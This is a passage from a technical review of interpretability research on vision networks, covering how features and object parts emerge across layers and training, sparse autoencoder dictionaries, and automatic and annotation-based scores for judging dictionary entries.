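Counting concepts over a whole network gives the opposite trend. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used CLIP to label the neurons of four vision transformers with common English words. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, many of them colours, while late layers had about twice as many, with more objects and organisms. The two results are compatible because early features serve many classes at once, while a late layer can hold many concepts in total but use only a couple of them for tow trucks. The study's word categories don't include object parts, so it can't show at which layer parts become common.

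Kowal and colleagues also found that background clusters were strongly linked to the class output. In the last two layers of a ResNet-50, more than half of the clusters for tow trucks were mainly background, whereas MViT had only one such cluster. Any count based on class evidence could therefore include background, such as the water in the lifeboat example.

A network can also represent the right parts and still misclassify the image. A ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, although the segments with the tricycle's wheel and handlebars were closest to clusters from the tricycle graph. Its folding hood and the background matched the rickshaw graph, and Kowal and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the error. Whether a classifier labels an image correctly is therefore a poor guide to whether it represented the parts.

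### When ears and whiskers become readable

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and used a learned dictionary to extract 10,000 features from its penultimate layer. They then tested how well a linear model could predict each feature's value from earlier layers.

A feature counts as complex here if it becomes predictable only late in the network. Its complexity is 1 minus the information that linear models recover about it, averaged across the layers. For example, if there are four layers and the information ranges from 0 to 1, a colour with values of .7, .8, .9 and 1 has a complexity of .15, while an ear with values of 0, 0, .2 and 1 has a complexity of .70.

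To see what the features represent, Fel and colleagues grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30. The simplest clusters responded to things like sky, sea, lines and blurred backgrounds. Clusters that responded to ears were among the complex ones, and those for whiskers and insect legs were the most complex. This supports the idea that networks assemble parts gradually and suggests that thin parts take the most computation.

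But the method starts from features at the end of the network. If a middle layer represents wheels and later layers merge them with the road, there may be no separate wheel feature to trace back. A linear model can also miss a feature that an earlier layer represents in a more complicated form, so the ear features may form earlier than the complexity scores imply.

The researchers also tested how early in training a linear model could read each of the final features from the penultimate layer. The correlation between complexity and lateness was close to .5, so features that need many layers tended to appear later in training.

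By contrast, the average complexity of the 1 per cent of features that most influenced the output fell after the start of training, meaning that the most important features became readable at earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sediment settling at the bottom. However, they extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the same important features may have moved to earlier layers, or the network may have come to depend on different, simpler ones.

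### Features that change layers

Following individual features can help tell these explanations apart. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) did this for ViT-Tiny, a small 12-layer transformer. They trained it on ImageNet's class labels for 300 epochs. At each checkpoint, they fitted a sparse autoencoder with 960 dictionary entries to each layer they examined.

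To recognise the same feature elsewhere, they ranked 50,000 test images by how strongly each feature responds to them and compared the rankings. If a layer 8 feature responds most to pictures of tubes, and a layer 6 feature ranks the images in nearly the same order, they treat the two as similar. They searched for matches both by applying the original autoencoder to the other layer's activations and by looking for the best match in that layer's own autoencoder. They used the higher of the two rank correlations as the score.

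For each epoch, Järve and colleagues then found the feature's centre by averaging the numbers of the layers where it had a high enough score, giving slightly more weight to better matches. Suppose a feature matches layers 7 and 9 equally well early in training, and layers 5 and 6 equally well at the end. Its centre moves from 8 to 5.5, a shift of 2.5 layers towards the input. They say a feature migrates if its centre shifts by more than one layer and its matches aren't spread widely over the network.

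Features migrated mostly early in training and mostly towards shallower layers. The average shift towards shallower layers reached about 2.5 layers, depending on the starting layer and epoch, while no more than 4 per cent of the features moved deeper. Features in deep layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers. A similar pattern appeared in a smaller dataset with ten broad classes.

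Järve and colleagues consider this consistent with the sedimentation that Fel and colleagues reported, and it makes it more plausible that features themselves move. However, the two studies used different networks, and Järve and colleagues didn't select features by importance. Their threshold is also lenient for features with weak matches. A layer counts if its score is above half of the feature's best score elsewhere, so a feature whose best match scores only .2 can be traced through the network with scores just above .1.

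Class-specific features became more common during training. They made up 8 per cent of the active features followed from epoch 1 (70 of 825) and 33 per cent of those followed from epoch 300 (461 of 1,406). Whether a feature was class-specific had no notable relation to how it migrated.

None of this tests object parts directly, because the autoencoders received only the vector that summarises the whole image. That vector could indicate that the image contains a wheel, but not which patch the wheel is in. Järve and colleagues left out the patches because information about the whole image can leak into them, which makes it harder to treat a patch feature as purely local. They also studied one small architecture, trained with class labels, and didn't repeat the training from different random starts.

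Still, migration would be a problem for anyone who compares checkpoints at a fixed layer. If a wheel pattern moves from layer 8 to layer 6 during training, clusters at layer 8 may match wheels less well at the end than halfway through, and the network would seem to have unlearned wheels. Scoring patch clusters at every layer, with the same masks and the same K for every checkpoint, would avoid this mistake. It should also take much less GPU time than training autoencoders throughout the network. Järve and colleagues used about 192 hours on one H200 GPU for that training and the comparisons.

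## Sparse dictionaries and automatic scores

K-means can put a patch showing a red wheel in only one group, even though it resembles both black wheels and red doors. A sparse autoencoder, a small network whose dictionary entries are directions in feature space, can describe the same patch as both "wheel" and "red". Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the patterns they showed to people, and Järve and colleagues used them to follow features through training.

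### How the dictionary works

The first half of the network, the encoder, computes one activation per entry from a region feature h:

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the feature from the activations:

ĥ = b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the direction of entry k. The network learns the directions, the weights W and the offsets b and c from unlabelled features, by minimizing

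L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of each activation, and λ sets its weight. The entries normally have length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by pairing tiny activations with very long entries.

If the entries are at right angles to one another, the best activation for each entry is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, where a is the amount of the feature that lies along the entry. With λ = 0.2, an amount of 2 becomes 1.9 and an amount of 0.05 becomes 0, so the penalty removes weak responses and slightly shrinks the others. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

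K-means minimizes the same reconstruction error as a sparse autoencoder, but it requires exactly one activation to be 1 and the rest 0, so each feature is reconstructed as its nearest centre. Deep feature factorization also relaxes this requirement, but it uses only a few factors, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has more entries than the feature has dimensions.

The table shows the difference for features with two numbers, again with λ = 0.2.

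| Patch | Feature | Activation of "wheel", (1, 0) | Activation of "red", (0, 1) | K-means with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wheel | (2, 0) | 1.9 | 0 | Group 1 |
| Red door | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.9 | Group 2 |
| Red wheel | (2, 2) | 1.9 | 1.9 | Either group, at equal cost |

With K = 3, the red wheel gets a group of its own, and still no group contains all the wheels.

The same problem can arise if the dictionary has room for a third entry, such as "red wheel" in the direction (0.71, 0.71). Describing the red wheel with "wheel" and "red" takes activations that add up to 3.8, while the new entry takes only 2.73. The penalty therefore favours the new entry, and "wheel" stops responding to red wheels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list two known failures of sparse autoencoders that match this example.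 Concepts that often occur together merge into one entry, and general entries stop responding to cases that specialized entries cover. The size of the dictionary therefore needs to be checked as carefully as K in k-means.

### Scoring entries without people

Inspecting thousands of dictionary entries by hand is impractical, so researchers score them automatically. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compares several of these scores, including two meant to show whether an entry has a single clear meaning.

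The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced, measures how alike the images are that activate an entry. For n images, it is

MS = Σ aᵢaⱼSᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images. Here aᵢ is the entry's activation in image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between images i and j, computed with a second image encoder. The score therefore depends on which images that encoder represents similarly. Chiaburu and colleagues used a standard vision transformer (ViT) to score entries from DINOv2.

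This score is poorly suited to judging parts because it compares whole photographs. A dictionary entry that detects wheels very well would respond to photographs of cars, buses and bicycles, which don't look much alike, so it would probably score lower than an entry that responded only to red sports cars on a racetrack.

The automatic interpretability score originated in research on language models. It measures whether a description of an entry is good enough to predict the entry's activations. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images with two outside models, LLaVA, which describes pictures, and the language model Gemma:

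1. Cut each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and have LLaVA describe the texture, shapes and colours in every square.
2. Find the ten photographs in which the entry is most active on average.
3. Show Gemma the captions from five of them, along with the entry's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. Ask it what the highly active squares have in common.
4. Show Gemma its own description and the captions from the other five photographs and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
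5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the description is no help.

Gemma described one entry as "green vegetation", and the description scored .76. In the first few squares, Gemma typically predicted 8 or 9 where the true activation was 5. A correlation isn't affected by such differences in level. It can also be high when the description is partly wrong. One of the squares used to write this description showed blue sky and had an activation of 6.

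When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score fell to −.01, so the captions do carry information about the entries. They also asked people to do the same task for two entries, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 photographs, Gemma's scores correlated with those of 16 participants at .62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .13 to .87. This modestly supports using the score for branches and water, but neither is a part of a bird. The method may suit small parts less well because each grid square is 56 pixels wide, so one caption may have to cover an eye, a beak and some of the background.

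### Why the two scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 12,288 entries on DINOv2's patch features for CUB-200-2011, then compared its entries with the raw features, the individual numbers in each patch vector. For the interpretability score, they examined up to 200 entries or raw features per layer, chosen for high average activation. That score uses patch-level information, while the monosemanticity score uses only the entry's highest activation in each photograph. They didn't score anything against part annotations.

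| Layer | Monosemanticity, raw | Monosemanticity, entries | Interpretability, raw | Interpretability, entries | Raw features without an interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .061 | .061 | .297 | .299 | 181 |
| 5 | .061 | .055 | .277 | .397 | 167 |
| 8 | .061 | .045 | .238 | .297 | 127 |
| Final | .060 | .050 | .276 | .349 | 2 |

At the final layer, raw features score higher on monosemanticity (.060 against .050), while dictionary entries score higher on interpretability (.349 against .276). The same is true at the other layers, though the differences at layer 2 are negligible.

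The formula for monosemanticity probably explains much of this. It divides by the number of all image pairs, including those in which the entry is inactive. Suppose there are four images. An entry that is fully active in two images with a similarity of .9, and inactive in the others, scores 2 × .9/12 = .15. An entry that is fully active in all four, and so doesn't discriminate between them, scores higher, at .30, even though their average similarity is only .3.

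The study's other results fit this explanation. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of dictionary on three networks and three datasets. The monosemanticity score fell as the dictionary became sparser in all nine combinations of network and dataset. For DINOv2 on birds, the score was .050 with half the entries active, .022 with a fifth active and .009 with under 1 per cent active. The interpretability scores were .349, .162 and .348, so the sparsest dictionary did as well as the densest. Rescaling a raw feature to between 0 and 1 also gives nearly every photograph some weight, which could be why the raw features score about .06 at every layer.

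The layer comparison uses the dictionary with half its entries active. Each patch therefore activates about 6,200 entries, although the original feature has only 384 numbers. The penalty was very weak (λ = 0.00001), and the encoder centred the responses before the ReLU step. Centring alone would leave about half of them positive. Such a dictionary probably does not test the idea of describing a patch with a few entries.

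Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more interpretable, since both scores peak before the final layer. For dictionary entries, monosemanticity is highest at layer 2 and interpretability at layer 5. But interpretability rises, falls and rises again across layers, so the peak at layer 5 could be a chance result from one dictionary. The scores for raw features are even less certain, because at layer 2, 181 of the 200 features dropped out when their actual and predicted activations were all zero, leaving an average based on 19. Captions about texture, shape and colour may also raise the scores of layers that represent those properties, whether or not those layers represent parts.

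The two scores were not strongly correlated across the 27 dictionaries. Good reconstruction did not guarantee a high interpretability score either. Every dictionary explained at least 89 per cent of the variation in the features, but average interpretability ranged from .02 to .43.

### Checking entries against people's concepts

Klotz and colleagues tested dictionary entries against human-annotated concepts. They used whole-image vectors from the last layers of CLIP and DINOv2, so their results don't directly concern patches or middle layers. The concepts were 312 attributes from CUB-200-2011, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast, and the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The bird attributes describe properties of parts, but the annotations record only whether an attribute is present in the photograph, not where it appears.

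For each attribute, the researchers looked for entries that are active in the right photographs. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of correct photographs that the entry finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose photographs 1 to 4 show a striped breast, and entry A is active in 1 and 2. Its precision is 1 and its recall is .5, so its F1 is .67. Entry B is active in 3, 4 and 5. If a photograph counts when either entry is active, the pair has a precision of .8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of .89. The search adds entries one at a time, up to three, and stops when another no longer helps. In the tests, sets of entries matched attributes better than single entries did.

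Like the pooled filters of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, these sets can't require two entries to respond together. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly represented by one entry for stripes and another for bellies. A set that responds when either entry does would also respond to a bird with a plain belly or one with striped wings.

Large dictionaries match some attributes by luck, so the researchers also scored an untrained dictionary and random activations. The matching scores dropped clearly in both cases, as they should, but the monosemanticity score barely changed, so it can't reliably show whether a dictionary's entries agree with people's concepts. Another automatic score, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours after encoding, was even higher for the untrained dictionary. The study did not include the automatic interpretability score, and Chiaburu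 and colleagues' control shuffled the captions but kept the trained dictionary, so it remains uncertain whether a high interpretability score predicts a match with annotated concepts.

Even a good match can be misleading about parts. For "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs with the strongest activations showed orange plumage on the bird's underparts, so the entries had captured the colour but not its place on the body. For the COCO category "sports ball", the top four photographs were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball.

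To separate a concept from things that usually accompany it, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, such as one where a solid breast becomes spotted while the pose and background stay the same, and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes with one kind of object removed. If the matched entries represent the attribute, they should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears.

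The score for the bird pairs is the average change in the entries for the added attribute minus the average change in the entries for the removed attribute. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" entries switch on 40 times and off 5 times, an average change of .35, and the "solid" entries switch on 10 times and off 30 times, an average change of −.20. The score is then .35 − (−.20) = .55. Untrained dictionaries and random activations scored close to zero on this test.

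Dictionaries that matched the annotations better didn't always respond better to the edits. For CLIP on birds, one type of dictionary matched best with 2,048 entries, but its response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In 21 per cent of cases on the bird pairs, entries for attributes that the edits weren't meant to change also switched. Klotz and colleagues consider this rate low, but it makes a small response to the intended change hard to interpret.

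An entry doesn't raise the test score just by representing a part. An entry for a bird's breast, for example, should stay active whether the breast is solid or spotted, so it would add nothing to the score. The COCO pairs remove whole objects. A direct test for parts would remove only the beak from a bird or the wheels from a car.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary entries with WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts. They trained dictionaries on whole-image vectors from all 40 layers of a large DINOv2. For each entry, they found the smallest WordNet category containing every ImageNet class the entry responds to, then calculated the share of that category's classes that activate the entry. The share was above 99 per cent for 479 of 491,520 entries, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions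 and none of the 61,440 raw features. Examples from a late layer include whales and woodwind instruments. Training clearly made a difference, but such entries make up only 0.1 per cent of the total, and none of the categories is an object part.

### Where an entry is active and what activates it

Dictionaries trained on local features seem better suited to finding parts, because they show where each entry responds. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used entries from a dictionary trained on DINOv2 features to detect insect parts. They selected entries that are more common in one species than in its genus, drew a box around the area where each entry responded, and asked a vision-language model to describe it. One description was "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." The method produced about 80,000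 descriptions for 19,000 photographs.

Three experts rated samples of the descriptions, but they didn't score the boxes against masks of legs or wings. A plausible description is limited evidence about the entry, because the model that wrote the description can recognise a leg without the dictionary. The method also assumes that the active area contains what the entry represents.

That assumption can fail in a vision transformer, where each patch's features can include information from the rest of the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested it on patch features from CLIP. In one picture, an entry they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused the activation. Someone who looked only at the active patch would have concluded that the entry represented floors.

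To find the cause, Han and colleagues traced the entry's activation back through the network and divided the credit for it among the patches of the original image, which gave a map of the entry's effective receptive field. They checked the maps by adding patches to a blank image in order of credit and measuring how quickly the activation recovered. For example, if the first four patches bring it to 60, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of its original value, the average is 83 per cent, whereas if adding the four most active patches brings it to 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent, the average is 45 per cent. In the experiments, ordering patches by credit worked better than ordering them by activation at every layer tested.

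One dictionary entry seemed to respond to open mouths, but the maps showed that it also depended on the eyes and nose. Han and colleagues call it a "roaring face" entry. Its most active patches alone would have suggested that it captured a single part rather than a larger arrangement.

This kind of mismatch occurred mostly in late layers. The researchers inspected the first 100 entries at each layer, and at layer 22 about 14 per cent were active in the wrong place. Such entries were rare before layer 9, and all of those were active only in the vector that summarizes the whole image. Activation maps may therefore be more trustworthy in the earlier half of this network. The counts rest on personal judgement, though, and the study had no part annotations. A mostly blank image is also an unusual input, so the network may not process the remaining patches as it would in a photograph.

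### Changing the entry itself

Even if an entry activates on the right patch, it may be responding to any of several properties of that patch. A patch showing a white tail, for example, contains a tail, feathers and the colour white. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such properties in *From Activation to Intervention* by changing the entry and turning the result back into a picture. They used DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 on photographs of birds, cars and ImageNet objects.

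For an entry with activation zₖ in a patch, they replaced the patch feature h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zₖdₖ

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the entry's contribution, and values above 1 strengthen it. For example, if the activation is 0.5, setting γ to 3 adds one full length of dₖ. Gu and colleagues changed only the patches that account for most of the entry's activation, ran them through the network's last layer, and used a separate decoder to turn the output into an image.

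The photographs that most strongly activated one patch entry showed birds with pale tails, so the entry could have represented the tail itself, its pose or flight. When the researchers strengthened the entry, the tail became whiter but stayed in place. The entry therefore seems to represent white tail feathers rather than tails in general.

To test whether such pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two new photographs activates an entry more strongly. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for patch entries from DINOv3.

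| Evidence given to the model | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description only | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Photographs with strong activations | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Photographs with strong and weak activations | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus pictures of the changed entry | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding the pictures helped in seven of the study's eight combinations of network and dataset, but by less than two points each time. Photographs with weak activations helped much more. The low figures for written descriptions also suggest a limit of the automatic interpretability score, which is based on predictions made from a one-sentence description and captions. An entry may respond to something consistent that a sentence doesn't capture.

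The decoder may also introduce errors. If strengthening an entry makes the decoder draw more of what the entry represents, the entry should be more active when the network processes the new picture. For patch entries, activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the visible change is poor evidence of what the entry means.

The figure for whole-image entries was 87.0 per cent. Gu and colleagues couldn't draw these entries directly, so they traced each one back to the patch entries that influence it and changed those together. Changing one whole-image entry for cars in this way made the headlights taller and brighter. For birds, this method controlled a whole-image entry more selectively than following its gradient directly, but only when they changed at least 32 patch entries at a time. Some of these patch entries represented colour or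 shape, and others represented the presence of an object.

None of the examples was checked against part masks, and making a tail whiter doesn't test whether an entry represents tails. Editing the photographs would be a more direct test. If an entry represents tails, it should stay active when someone paints a white tail brown and become inactive when they remove the tail. An entry for white feathers should become inactive in both cases, unless the bird has white feathers elsewhere.
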